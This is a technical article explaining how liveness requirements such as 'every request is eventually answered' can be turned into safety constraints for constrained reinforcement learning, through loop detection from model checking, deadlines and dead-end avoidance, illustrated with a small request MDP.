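# Turning liveness requirements into safety constraints for reinforcement learning

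## Safety properties, liveness properties and constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds requirements that the agent must meet along the way. Most of its methods are designed for requirements of the form "never enter one of these states", such as a robot never hitting a wall or a vehicle never exceeding a speed limit. Computer scientists call these safety properties. Other requirements, called liveness properties, state that something must eventually happen, such as a server answering every request or a spacecraft docking. Some techniques turn a liveness property into a safety property that a constrained learner can enforce, but each either alters the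 requirement or relies on an assumption about the environment.

### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

Leslie Lamport (1977) introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, while looking for a way to prove that programs with several concurrent processes work correctly. He defined a safety property as one stating that something will not happen, and a liveness property as one stating that something must happen. In his first example, a producer process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer process takes them out. The requirement that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer is a safety property, while the requirement that the consumer eventually receives each message would be a liveness property. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

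Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the formal definitions of safety and liveness now in general use in *Defining Liveness*. They model a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property Φ as the set of runs that satisfy it. They treat a run that stops as repeating its final state forever.

- Φ is a safety property if every run outside Φ has a finite beginning α such that no infinite continuation β puts the whole run αβ back in Φ.
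- Φ is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some infinite continuation β that puts αβ in Φ.

A beginning that no continuation can repair is usually called a bad prefix. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) gives the example of requiring a sequence of digits to consist only of 0s or only of 1s. Every violation contains a 01 or a 10, which nothing later can undo. Whether a digit breaks the requirement depends on the digits before it. Every violation of a safety property therefore occurs at a specific step, when the first bad prefix is complete, whereas a liveness property has no bad prefixes.

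Many requirements are neither pure safety properties nor pure liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property Φ is the intersection of a safety property, which consists of all runs that contain no bad prefix for Φ, and a liveness property, which consists of the runs in Φ together with all runs that do contain a bad prefix. A constrained learner could enforce the safety part and leave the rest to the reward. But if Φ is already a liveness property, it has no bad prefixes, so its safety part is the set of all runs and forbids nothing.

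Spacecraft docking illustrates the difference between safety and liveness. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) uses deep reinforcement learning to train a controller that brings one spacecraft to another. The safety requirement is a speed limit that falls as the craft get closer. The liveness requirement is that the moving craft eventually enter a square 0.7 metres wide around the target. A single reading above the speed limit proves a safety violation, but an hour's log without docking doesn't prove a liveness violation, because the craft might still dock later.

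### Temporal operators and the response property

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard notation for requirements on infinite runs. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) express some classic control tasks in this notation. Keeping a pole balanced on a cart is G up, a safety property. Getting a car to the top of a hill is F goal, a liveness property. The formula a ∧ X a requires a to hold for the first two steps, so two steps are enough to decide whether the formula holds.

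The liveness requirement that matters most here is the response property, which applies whenever a condition p calls for an event q:

G(p → F q)

In words, at every step, if p holds then q holds at that step or later. "Every request eventually gets an answer" has this form. Alpern and Schneider call it a leads-to property and class it as liveness provided that q is possible at all. To see what a violation looks like, push the negation inwards one operator at a time. "Not always" becomes "at some point not", and "not eventually" becomes "always not":

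¬G(p → F q) = F(p ∧ ¬F q) = F(p ∧ G ¬q)

A violation of the response property, F(p ∧ G ¬q), means that p holds at some step and q does not hold at that step or any later one. A finite run can show that p held, but it cannot establish G ¬q, which covers infinitely many steps. For example, if p held at step 3 and q has been absent from then until step 1,000, the run can still be extended with a state in which q holds, repeated forever. Every occurrence of p then has a q at or after it, so the extended run satisfies the response property. The same extension works for a finite run of any length, so no finite run proves F(p ∧ G ¬q).

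The plain requirement F q is slightly easier to handle because a finite run can prove that it holds. Once q has occurred, F q is satisfied however the run continues. Kupferman and Vardi call such a finite run a good prefix. A response property generally has no good prefixes, since p may hold again later and q may then fail to follow.

The same difficulty appears in software designed to separate safety and liveness requirements automatically. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) translate a robot's task from temporal logic into an automaton, a state machine that tracks progress through the task. They find the automaton states from which no path leads to acceptance and forbid transitions into them. This yields usable constraints for a task that combines goals with prohibitions, but none for G(p → F q) alone. Such a state corresponds to a bad prefix,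 and the formula has no bad prefixes.

### Rewards, costs and constrained MDPs

Reinforcement learning usually represents the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability for each action. Its discounted reward is

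$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that arrives after $t$ steps counts for $\gamma^t$, so the agent values early reward more than late reward.

A constrained MDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$. The agent maximises $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$, where $J_c$ is the same discounted sum as $J_r$ with costs in place of rewards. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the constraint. One popular choice assigns a cost of 1 to each visit to designated unsafe states and bounds the expected total. Others bound the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state, or require that the cost stay under its limit with probability 1. In all seven, the learner receives the cost, or a signal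 that a state is unsafe, at particular steps.

Requirements about history fit this scheme once the state includes that history. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, do this for safety properties whose bad prefixes a finite state machine can recognise. They run this machine, called a monitor, alongside the environment to form a product MDP, in which each state pairs an environment state with a monitor state. When the monitor recognises a bad prefix, the product enters a state labelled "unsafe", and the learner registers a cost of 1. The probability of violating the original property then equals the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state in the product. They caution that an ordinary constrained MDP enforces safety only in expectation, so some runs can contain violations even when the average cost stays under its limit.

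### Why an event's permanent absence has no cost

A monitor for a response property has no step at which to enter its error state. Suppose a designer wants a cost that is positive on exactly those runs in which p holds and q never follows. The cost must be incurred at some step $t$ and can depend only on the history up to $t$. If q can still occur after $t$, the same history also begins a run in which q occurs later, and that run incurs the same cost even though it satisfies the requirement. Adding memory to the monitor doesn't help, because the argument already lets the cost depend on the entire history.

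The proviso about the environment matters because the definition of liveness ranges over all sequences of states, including sequences that a given environment could never produce. If the agent drives into a pit from which no policy leads to q, failure is certain from the step at which it enters, even though the formula has no bad prefix. This gap between the formula and the environment makes dead-end avoidance possible.

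An alternative is to assign a cost of 1 to every step on which p's demand remains open. A wait of $n$ steps then has a discounted cost of $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$, and an endless wait has a cost of $1/(1-\gamma)$. On a single run, any limit below $1/(1-\gamma)$ excludes the endless wait, but it also excludes every finite wait beyond a certain length, so it implicitly sets a deadline. The limit in a constrained MDP applies to the expected cost, so some runs may still wait forever if enough others have short waits.

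Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) write in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* that scalar rewards and costs have limited ability to directly specify recurrence, the requirement that a run visit some set of states infinitely often. They also identify a case in which a scalar signal works, which is when the target states are absorbing, meaning that the run never leaves them. A reward of 1 per step spent there then has a long-run average equal to the probability of reaching them. But no finite part of the run determines that average, and a discounted sum of the same reward conflates whether the run reaches the target with how soon it does. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, criticise discounting in tasks that never end because it favours short-term gains, and moving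 $\gamma$ close to 1 to compensate makes learning slow and potentially unstable.

Turning a liveness property into a safety property means that each violation occurs at a definite step, but it doesn't by itself make the requirement learnable with a guarantee. Yang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy, with high probability and after finitely many interactions with an unknown environment, only for formulas that are always decided within some fixed number of steps. This excludes both the liveness property F goal and the safety property G ¬q. Their argument uses an environment where the decisive transition has a tiny unknown probability ε. The agent sees that transition in N attempts with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which is negligible for any N if ε is small enough. "Reach the goal within k steps" qualifies because k steps decide it, but the safety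 property "answer every request within k steps" doesn't qualify if the stream of requests never ends.

### The request example

A very small MDP is enough to show how the transformations behave. In state P a request is pending, and in state D it is done. Every run starts in P.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | WORK | 1 | P |
| P | SERVE | 0 | D with probability 0.9, otherwise P |
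| D | any | 0 | D |

The discount factor is 0.9, and the requirement is F D, which means that the run must eventually reach D. The full response property G(p → F q), where p is "the request is pending" and q is "the request is done", is equivalent to F D here because the only request is there from the start and D is absorbing. The agent earns reward only by choosing WORK, which leaves the request pending.

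There are three ways to obtain an error state from a requirement like this one. Loop detection, which comes from the automatic verification of hardware and software, reports an error when a run returns to an earlier state with the request still pending and no service in between, because the system could repeat that loop forever. A deadline replaces "eventually" with "within k steps", and the monitor enters its error state if k steps pass without the required event. Dead-end avoidance sets no time limit and reports an error when the system enters a state from which no policy can reach the required event.

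## How model checking turns a liveness property into a safety property

Loop detection is based on a verification technique called model checking. A model checker takes a description of a finite-state system and a requirement, and determines whether every possible run of the system satisfies the requirement. If not, it returns a run that violates the requirement as a counterexample. Checking a safety property means searching for a path from an initial state to an error state. Many tools do this efficiently, but some can check only safety properties, and users of a commercial tool usually can't change its code.

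*Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) changes the system being checked and leaves the model checker as it is. The translation adds a few variables to the system's description so that the new system can reach an error state exactly when the original has a run that violates the liveness property.

### Why a loop is enough

In a system with |S| states, a counterexample to the requirement F q is an infinite run on which q never holds. After |S| steps, the run has occupied |S| + 1 positions, so at least one state has occurred twice. Since the system went from that state back to itself once, it can repeat the same stretch forever. This gives a lasso, an infinite run made of a finite start and a loop. The lasso contains only states from the original run, so q never holds on it either. Therefore, if any run of a finite system violates F q, some lasso does too, and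 a lasso has a finite description.

This is consistent with liveness properties having no bad prefixes. A run that has returned to an earlier state without reaching q may still leave the loop and reach q later. The repeated state shows only that the system has another run, which stays in the loop forever and never reaches q. That is enough for a verifier to show a violation, because the requirement must hold on all runs.

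### Counting to the number of states

The simplest way to use this fact is to count steps. If a finite system can run for |S| steps without q, it has a lasso without q, so "eventually q" is equivalent to "q within |S| steps". Biere and colleagues implement the bounded requirement by adding a step counter and a flag, `live`, which becomes true one step after q first holds and stays true. The safety property is that `live` is true whenever the counter has reached |S|.

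The example is a counter modulo 4. Its variable `state` ranges from −1 to 3, starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step, returning to 0 after 3. From −1 the system would move to 0, but no transition leads to −1. The requirement that `state` eventually equals −1 is therefore false. The system has five states, so the error must show at step 5. By then the run has gone through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, `live` is still false, and the model checker reports a violation.

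The bound |S| leaves the requirement unchanged only because it is so large. The much shorter deadlines that a designer might give a learner could change the requirement. But the size of the bound also makes the counter translation impractical. A circuit with 20 bits of memory can have about a million states, so the search would have to go about a million steps deep even if the loop were two steps long. Biere and colleagues include this translation for illustration and recommend a different one.

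### Recording a state and waiting for its return

The state-recording translation stores one earlier state and reports an error when the system returns to it without having satisfied q. It adds four variables:

- `save` is a free input, which may be true or false at any step.
- `saved` becomes true one step after `save` is first true and then stays true.
- `loop` holds a copy of the state at the step where `save` was first true. Nothing overwrites it afterwards.
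- `live` becomes true one step after q first holds and then stays true, as before.

The system has "looped" when `saved` is true and the current state equals `loop`. The safety property is G(looped → live). On the modulo-4 counter, the shortest violation sets `save` to true at the start:

| Step | state | save | saved | loop | live | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | true | false | none yet | false | no |
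| 1 | 1 | any | true | 0 | false | no |
| 2 | 2 | any | true | 0 | false | no |
| 3 | 3 | any | true | 0 | false | no |
| 4 | 0 | any | true | 0 | false | yes |

If `save` is first true at step 2, the copy is 2 and the error comes at step 6. If `save` is never true, no error occurs. The model checker explores all these possibilities, and one that leads to an error is enough to show that the property fails. The free input is necessary because nobody knows in advance which state will start a loop.

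Without the one-step delay in `saved`, every state would match its own copy as soon as it was recorded. `live` can also lag by one step because the run has already visited the state that closes the loop, so the flag already covers it. Suppose the requirement were that `state` eventually equals 3, which is true. Then `live` would be true from step 4 on, and no loop can close before then, so no choice of `save` would produce an error.

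### The construction and its proof

Formally, the original system has a finite set of states S, some initial states and a transition relation T, where T(s, s′) means that the system can move from s to s′. Every state has at least one successor. The translated system has the state set

$$S \times (S \cup \{\bot\}) \times \{0,1\}$$

A state of the translated system is therefore a triple $(s, \hat{s}, x)$, which holds the current state $s$, the recorded copy $\hat{s}$ and the flag $x$ for `live`. The symbol ⊥ stands for "nothing recorded yet". Runs start in $(s_0, \bot, 0)$, where $s_0$ is an initial state of the original system. A move from $(s, \hat{s}, x)$ to $(s', \hat{s}', x')$ is possible when all of these hold:

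- T(s, s′), so the first component follows the original system.
- Either $\hat{s}' = \hat{s}$, or $\hat{s} = \bot$ and $\hat{s}' = s$. The system may record its current state, but only once.
- $x' = 1$ if q holds in $s$, and $x' = x$ otherwise.

The error states are the triples with $s = \hat{s}$ and $x = 0$. The two extra components don't add or remove any of the original system's moves. Biere and colleagues prove that every run of the original system satisfies F q if and only if the translated system can't reach an error state.

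In one direction, suppose the original system has a run $s_0, s_1, \dots$ on which q never holds. Because S is finite, there are steps $l \le k$ with $s_{k+1} = s_l$. The translated system can follow the same run and save a copy of the state at step $l$. At step $k+1$ the current state equals the copy and the flag is still 0, so the translated system is in an error state.

Conversely, suppose that the translated system reaches an error state at step $k+1$. The copy equals the current state, so it isn't ⊥, and the system must have recorded it at some step $l \le k$. Hence $s_{k+1} = s_l$. The flag is 0, so q held at none of the steps from 0 to $k$. Now take the run $s_0, \dots, s_k$ and continue it by repeating $s_l, \dots, s_k$ forever. The only move to check is the one from $s_k$ back to $s_l$, which is legal because the system moved from $s_k$ to $s_{k+1} = s_l$. The result is a legal infinite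 run on which q never holds.

### Response properties and fairness

The flag `live` covers the whole run, which is right for F q but wrong for the response property G(p → F q), where an early q doesn't answer a later request p. Adding a bit, `pending`, to the system's state fixes this. The bit is true from any step where p holds without q until the next q. The translated system then records a state only while `pending` is true, and it enters an error state if the recorded state returns with no q since the recording.

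Biere and colleagues handle the rest of linear temporal logic with a more general method that uses fairness constraints. A fairness constraint is a set of states that a run must visit infinitely often to count. Engineers use these constraints to exclude runs that the real system would never produce. In one of the paper's examples, two tasks each count from 0 to 7, and only one of them gets a turn at each step. The requirement is that eventually both tasks have reached 7. A run in which the first task gets every turn violates this requirement, but a reasonable scheduler would never produce such a run.

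The translation handles this by adding a flag for each constraint. The flag becomes true if the constraint holds at some point between the recording and the return. The safety property becomes G(looped ∧ fair → live), where `fair` means all these flags are true. A loop in which the second task never gets a turn no longer produces an error, because the second task's flag stays false. A loop in which both tasks get turns can't close before both have reached 7, since each turn moves an unfinished task to a state it has never been in. The requirement therefore holds under fairness.

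Temporal logic requirements fit this scheme because a standard construction turns the negation of any such requirement into an automaton with its own fairness constraints. A fair loop in the combination of the system and this automaton is then a violation of the requirement. Schuppan's doctoral thesis, *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking to Find Shortest Counterexamples* (2006), extends the approach to all omega-regular properties, which are the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise.

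### What the copy costs

The translated system has 2·|S|·(|S| + 1) states, so its size grows with the square of the original. The modulo-4 counter goes from 5 states to 60, and a system with 20 bits goes from about a million states to about two trillion. The number of variables only roughly doubles, since each variable needs one copy and the flags take a few extra bits. The bound on search depth grows only linearly. If d steps are enough to get from any state to any other state reachable from it in the original system, 4d + 3 steps are enough in the translated one. A breadth-first search also finds the shortest counterexample, which makes the bug easier to understand.

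Biere and colleagues tested the translation on the protocol that devices on a FireWire bus use to elect a leader. For four devices with two ports each, the standard liveness algorithm needed 129 search iterations to verify the correct protocol, and the translated version needed 36. But each iteration took much longer, so the total time rose from 357 to 1,376 seconds. When the protocol contained a deliberate bug, the translated version took 644 seconds to detect the violation and compute a counterexample, compared with 205 for the standard algorithm. The state-recording translation did much better against the counter method. On a 16-step counter that could skip ahead, so that a loop took only two steps, state recording found the violation in 2 iterations, while the counter method took 17.

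### Algorithms that avoid the copy

Later model checkers use solvers for Boolean formulas (SAT solvers), and doubling the variables can be a serious burden for them. Several algorithms therefore still use a safety checker for liveness but drop the stored copy. They work with requirements of the form FG ¬b, which means that the signal b occurs only finitely often. Any requirement in linear temporal logic can be put in this form, where b is the acceptance signal of the automaton for the requirement's negation. A counterexample is a lasso with b somewhere in its loop.

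*A Liveness Checking Algorithm that Counts* (Claessen and Sörensson, 2012) introduces k-liveness, an algorithm that looks for a number k such that b occurs at most k times on any run. "At most k times" is a safety property, since the (k + 1)th occurrence completes a bad prefix. The algorithm tries k = 0, 1, 2, and so on until a safety check succeeds. If FG ¬b is true in a finite system, a suitable k must exist. Otherwise some run would contain more occurrences of b than the system has states, so two of them would fall in the same state, and repeating the loop between them forever would give a run where b occurs infinitely often.

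Counting occurrences works in some cases where counting steps doesn't. Claessen and Sörensson give a system in which b can occur only once, but after an arbitrarily long wait. There is no fixed number of steps after which b can be ruled out, yet k = 1 proves the requirement. For a response property with no fairness constraints, b can mark the steps at which one freely chosen request is still waiting. Then k bounds the waiting time, and k-liveness in effect searches for a deadline that the system already meets. With fairness constraints, b can instead mark the end of each round in which every constraint has held once. A fair scheduler may take arbitrarily many steps to complete a round, so the number of rounds may be bounded even if the number of steps isn't.

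The k-liveness algorithm is weak at finding violations. A failed check means either that k is too small or that the requirement is false, and if the requirement is false, the algorithm can keep raising k indefinitely. In principle, a long enough trace must repeat a state, revealing a loop, but Claessen and Sörensson consider this unlikely to work well in practice. They recommend running k-liveness alongside bounded model checking, which searches for counterexamples up to a given length. Large values of k are also a problem. On one of their 52 benchmarks, a circuit containing a counter, the basic algorithm had reached k = 625 when it ran out of time. A preprocessing step that detects signals that must eventually stop changing reduced the required k to 0, and the proof then took less than a second.

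Ivrii, Nevo and Baumgartner (2018), in *k-FAIR = k-LIVENESS + FAIR*, combined k-liveness with an earlier algorithm called FAIR. When a check fails, k-FAIR takes a state with b from the failing run and tests whether the system can leave that state and return to it. If so, the requirement is false. Otherwise, the safety checker's proof typically covers many similar states, and the algorithm excludes all of them from future loops without having to raise k. The original translation still performed well in their tests. Followed by bounded model checking, it found 114 of the 117 violations detected by any method. Of the 131 true requirements that at least one method could prove, the translation with a modern safety checker proved 116, and the best variant of their algorithm proved 123. Running those two side by side proved all 131.

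In the most recent of these algorithms, rlive, Xia, Cimatti and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding the Shoals*, build the loop one piece at a time. The algorithm searches for a reachable state with b, then for another one reachable from there, and so on. If a state with b comes up twice, the pieces form a loop and the requirement is false. If the search gets stuck, the safety checker's proof identifies a region from which the system can visit b only finitely often. The algorithm calls this region a shoal, excludes it and backtracks. They compared the algorithms on 223 hardware benchmarks, with a limit of one hour and 8 GB of memory for each:

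| Algorithm | Solved | Requirement proved | Violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| rlive | 159 | 66 | 93 |
| k-liveness with bounded model checking | 146 | 61 | 85 |
| State-recording translation | 139 | 65 | 74 |
| k-liveness | 138 | 63 | 75 |
| k-FAIR | 124 | 54 | 70 |

Almost all of rlive's lead over the state-recording translation comes from the violations it found, since it proved only one more requirement. k-FAIR's low score is harder to interpret because Xia and colleagues wrote their own version of it, so the score reflects their implementation as well as the algorithm.

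### Systems with infinitely many states

All of these methods depend on a run having to repeat a state, which need not happen if the number of states is infinite. For example, a variable that starts at 0 and increases by 1 forever never equals −1, so the requirement that it eventually equals −1 is false. But no state occurs twice, so the translated system never reaches an error state and a safety checker would wrongly report that the requirement holds. The opposite mistake can't happen, because if the system returns to a recorded state without q, the loop is still a real counterexample.

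*Liveness Checking as Safety Checking for Infinite State Spaces* (Schuppan and Biere, 2005) extends the reduction to infinite-state systems. Schuppan's thesis names three settings in which a similar reduction works: regular model checking (which represents states as words and sets of states as finite automata), pushdown systems and timed automata. The last two have simple substitutes for a repeated state. A timed automaton's clocks take real-number values, but these fall into finitely many regions, and the automaton has the same possible future behaviour throughout a region. A pushdown system has a finite control unit and an unbounded stack. On any infinite run, some combination of control state and top stack symbol must recur without the stack dropping below its earlier level in between, and the system can then repeat that stretch forever.

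Liveness cannot be reduced to safety for arbitrary programs with unbounded memory. An exhaustive search eventually finds every reachable error state, so a general reduction would give a procedure that recognises every program that runs forever, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

### Current use on C programs

Ordinary C programs use machine integers of fixed size, so their state space is often finite, though enormous. Termination is the liveness property of most practical interest for these programs, and recent tools check it by state recording. Beyer, Jankola and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Program-Transformation Framework for Reducing Specifications to Reachability*, apply the translation to the program's source code. At the start of each loop iteration, the modified program may save the values of the variables that the loop uses. An added assertion fails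 if the same values ever recur, so any verifier that checks assertions can look for endless loops.

Beyer and colleagues tried this on 386 termination tasks. The verifier UAutomizer solved 305 of them with its own termination analysis and 327 when it checked the assertions in the modified programs. The benefit depends heavily on the verifier, since CPAchecker solved only 126 of the modified programs. The tasks contained no arrays or structures, which the implementation didn't support. Beyer and colleagues also describe how to treat other liveness properties, but they didn't implement this. They warn that their method can miss endless runs in programs with structures such as linked lists, because a list can keep growing and the program then never returns to an earlier state.

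Chien, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit-Based Program Verification*, translate the C program into a digital circuit and pass it to hardware model checkers. The circuit's memory holds the program's variables and its current location in the code. Their tool, CPV, considers only runs that haven't terminated, so it needs no `live` flag, and the error condition is that the current state equals the recorded one. On more than 16,000 termination and assertion-checking tasks, CPV came second in each category against five established verifiers.

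The method is sensitive to what counts as part of the state. CPV, for example, inserts counters into the program so that it can later report which inputs caused the endless loop. If the comparison included these counters, the program would return to an earlier state only after they overflowed and wrapped around. CPV therefore leaves them out, which is safe because they don't affect the rest of the program.

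### Existence and probability

The proof of the translation uses only one fact about a loop, which is that the system can repeat it, however unlikely that is. Chien and colleagues give an example program with two variables, a and b, that keeps looping as long as a ≤ b. Each iteration reads a new value for a from outside and sets b to 0, 1 or 2. CPV finds an endless run in which the inputs for a repeat the sequence 1, 0, 1. This correctly shows that the program may never terminate, since such inputs are possible. But if the inputs were random 32-bit numbers, the chance of continuing after any one iteration would be below one in a billion, and the program would stop with probability 1.

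A model checker of this kind treats everything undetermined in the same way, whether it is a scheduler's choice, a user's input or a coin toss. An engineer who knows that a loop can't go on forever has to state this as a fairness constraint, as Biere and colleagues did for the FireWire protocol. When two devices compete to be leader, each picks a short or a long wait, and they try again if they pick the same one. The model allows them to pick the same wait forever, so it needs a fairness constraint that their choices eventually differ. An MDP contains the probabilities that such a constraint stands in for, and a loop test that ignores them can reject a policy that satisfies the requirement with probability 1.

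## Setting a deadline and building an error state from it

With a deadline of k steps, the response property becomes G(p → F≤k q), where F≤k q means that q holds now or at one of the next k steps. This is a safety property, because if p holds and q does not hold then or within the next k steps, nothing later can repair the run. A monitor can detect the violation by counting steps, without analyzing which loops the system could repeat. However, someone has to choose k, and any choice makes the requirement stricter than the original.

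### The deadline monitor

The monitor has a timer, which is off at the start. At each step it applies four rules to the current state, for a deadline k of at least 1:

1. If q holds, switch the timer off.
2. If q doesn't hold and the timer is running, add 1 to it.
3. If q doesn't hold, the timer is off and p holds, start the timer at 0.
4. If the timer now shows k, enter the error state and stay there.

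With k = 3, a run might look like this:

| Step | p | q | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | 0 |
| 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| 2 | no | yes | off |
| 3 | yes | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | no | 1 |
| 5 | no | no | 2 |
| 6 | no | no | 3, error |

The second p, at step 1, doesn't get its own timer because a single q answers every earlier p. Suppose the oldest unanswered p held at step t. If q arrives by step t + k, it meets the deadline for that p and for every later p still waiting, since they have waited less time. If q hasn't arrived by then, the oldest p has missed its deadline and the run has violated the requirement, regardless of the others.

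When n clients each wait for their own reply, the monitor needs n timers, and their readings can combine in up to (k + 1)ⁿ ways. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (2010) describes an experiment in which a controller had to grant every client's request within two steps, with a separate safety automaton for each client. A tool constructed the controller, which had 3 states for two clients, 16 for three and 125 for four.

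With one timer, the state space grows modestly. The timer is either off or shows a number from 0 to k − 1, so it has k + 1 possible values. If a single state stands for all errors, the product MDP has at most (k + 1)·|S| + 1 states, where |S| is the number of states in the environment. In the request example with k = 10, this bound is 23, but only 12 states can occur because the timer always runs while the request is pending and is always off once the request is done.

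A large k also needn't make the requirement long. Without a bounded operator, F≤3 q becomes q ∨ X(q ∨ X(q ∨ X q)), which grows with every extra step. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications (Full Version)* (2023) therefore uses a logic that writes k in binary. Similarly, *Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* (2020) represents safety automata symbolically instead of listing their states. A timer that counts to 1,000 then fits in ten bits. This compact encoding helps only if the learner can generalise between timer readings, for example with a neural network that takes the reading as an input. A learner that stores a separate value for each state still needs experience of every reading.

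### Why a deadline is stricter than "eventually"

Any run that meets the deadline also satisfies the original requirement. If p holds at step t, the deadline guarantees that q holds at some step between t and t + k, so F q holds at t. This is true for every t at which p holds, so the run satisfies G(p → F q).

A run can satisfy the original requirement and still miss the deadline, for example if p holds only at step 0 and q first holds at step k + 1. This run would meet a longer deadline, but some runs satisfy the original requirement and miss every fixed deadline. Suppose requests keep arriving, and the first waits 1 step for its answer, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. Every request gets an answer, but for any k, the (k + 1)th request misses the deadline.

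*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) treats the longest response time in a run as a quantity to monitor, so k need not be fixed beforehand. If the longest response time exceeds some value v, a finite part of the run proves it. The monitor therefore reports the longest wait so far, which never decreases. In the run with ever longer waits, every request is answered, but the reported wait eventually exceeds every v. Requiring a finite longest response time is therefore stricter than requiring a response to every request.

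The counter translation from model checking sets the deadline k to the number of states. This is equivalent to the original liveness requirement only because every possible run, however unlikely, must reach q. In an environment with chance events, a policy may reach q with probability 1 and yet have no fixed limit on the number of steps it takes.

### The request example with a deadline

In the request example, a deadline of k steps gives the agent k actions before the monitor enters its error state, which ends the run. Each SERVE fails independently with probability 0.1, so even an agent that always chooses SERVE misses the deadline with probability 0.1ᵏ. This is one in 100,000 for k = 5 and above zero for every finite k. Always choosing SERVE meets the original requirement F D with probability 1, but no policy can meet a deadline with probability 1. Adding the deadline therefore makes a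 feasible hard constraint infeasible.

Synthesis methods that treat the environment as an opponent have the same problem. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications (Full Version)* translates requirements into a game in which the system must avoid unsafe states whatever the environment does. If the opponent decides whether SERVE succeeds, it can make every attempt fail, so the system loses for every k.

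The designer therefore has to choose an acceptable miss probability δ as well as k. The agent needs enough tries to make 0.1ᵐ no larger than δ, so δ = 0.001 takes three. The best policy puts these three tries at the very end. WORK earns more the earlier it comes, because of the discount factor, and a successful SERVE stops the agent from earning anything further. So the agent chooses WORK for k − 3 steps and then SERVE until it succeeds or time runs out. Its discounted reward is

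$$1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{k-4} = \frac{1 - 0.9^{k-3}}{0.1}$$

| Deadline k | Steps of WORK | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 7 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 17 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 47 | 9.9 |

An agent that ignored the request and chose WORK forever would earn 10, so a deadline of 50 steps reduces reward very little. But a longer deadline delays the response to every request, not just a few unlucky ones, because the agent doesn't try SERVE until three steps before the end. The agent always earns more with a longer deadline, so reward alone can't determine k. The environment sets a lower limit, which is three steps here, but any upper limit has to come from outside the MDP, based on how much harm a late answer does.

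A smaller δ reduces the reward much more when the deadline is short than when it is long. Lowering the miss probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 takes one more SERVE, which reduces the reward from 1.9 to 1.0 when k = 5 and by less than 0.1 per cent when k = 50.

Waiting until the last moment to serve also leaves no room for error in the model. If SERVE's true success probability were 0.8 instead of 0.9, three tries would all fail with probability 0.008, eight times the limit. A designer who doubts the estimate can set δ lower than the application needs, which makes the agent start earlier.

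This works only if the agent can see the timer. Otherwise, the agent is in the same state P at every step while it waits, so the best it can do is choose SERVE with some fixed probability each time. To keep the miss probability at 0.001 with k = 10, it would have to choose SERVE about 55 per cent of the time from the start. Its reward would be about 0.8, compared with 5.2 for the agent that sees the timer.

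### Requests that keep arriving

Suppose a new request arrives each time the agent has dealt with the last one, and each request independently misses its deadline with probability 0.001. The probability of no misses in 1,000 requests is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In 10,000 requests it is about 0.005 per cent, and over an endless run it is zero.

More careful service only postpones the first miss. An agent that always chooses SERVE with k = 10 misses one deadline in ten billion, so in an endless run it satisfies the deadline version of the property with probability 0. It still satisfies the original response property with probability 1, because it eventually answers every request.

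The remedy is to limit how often misses may happen. One option is a limit per horizon, which bounds the probability of any miss among the first N requests. If the designer accepts a total probability of ε, each request can have a miss probability of up to ε/N, because the probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the requests' miss probabilities. For 1,000 requests and ε = 0.01, each request may miss with probability 0.00001, which requires five tries at SERVE. With k = 10, this reduces the reward from a single request from 5.2 to 4.1. With a fixed horizon, whether the requirement is met also depends on only finitely many steps, and Yang and colleagues found that learning guarantees are possible under that condition.

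A designer can limit total misses over an endless run only if the deadlines grow. If the ith request may miss its deadline with a probability proportional to 1/i², the sum of these probabilities is finite and the designer can scale it down to any ε. The agent then needs two more tries for every tenfold increase in i, so any fixed deadline k eventually becomes too short.

The other option is a limit per request, which lets misses go on forever but keeps each one unlikely. This requires a change to the monitor, since an error state that the run never leaves can record only one miss. The simplest change is to record a cost of 1 at each miss and switch the timer off. But if p holds only at the step where a request arrives, the agent then has no further reason to serve a late request, because its cost has already been recorded and no timer is running for it. This doesn't happen in the request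 example, because p holds for as long as the request is pending and rule 3 starts the timer again at the next step.

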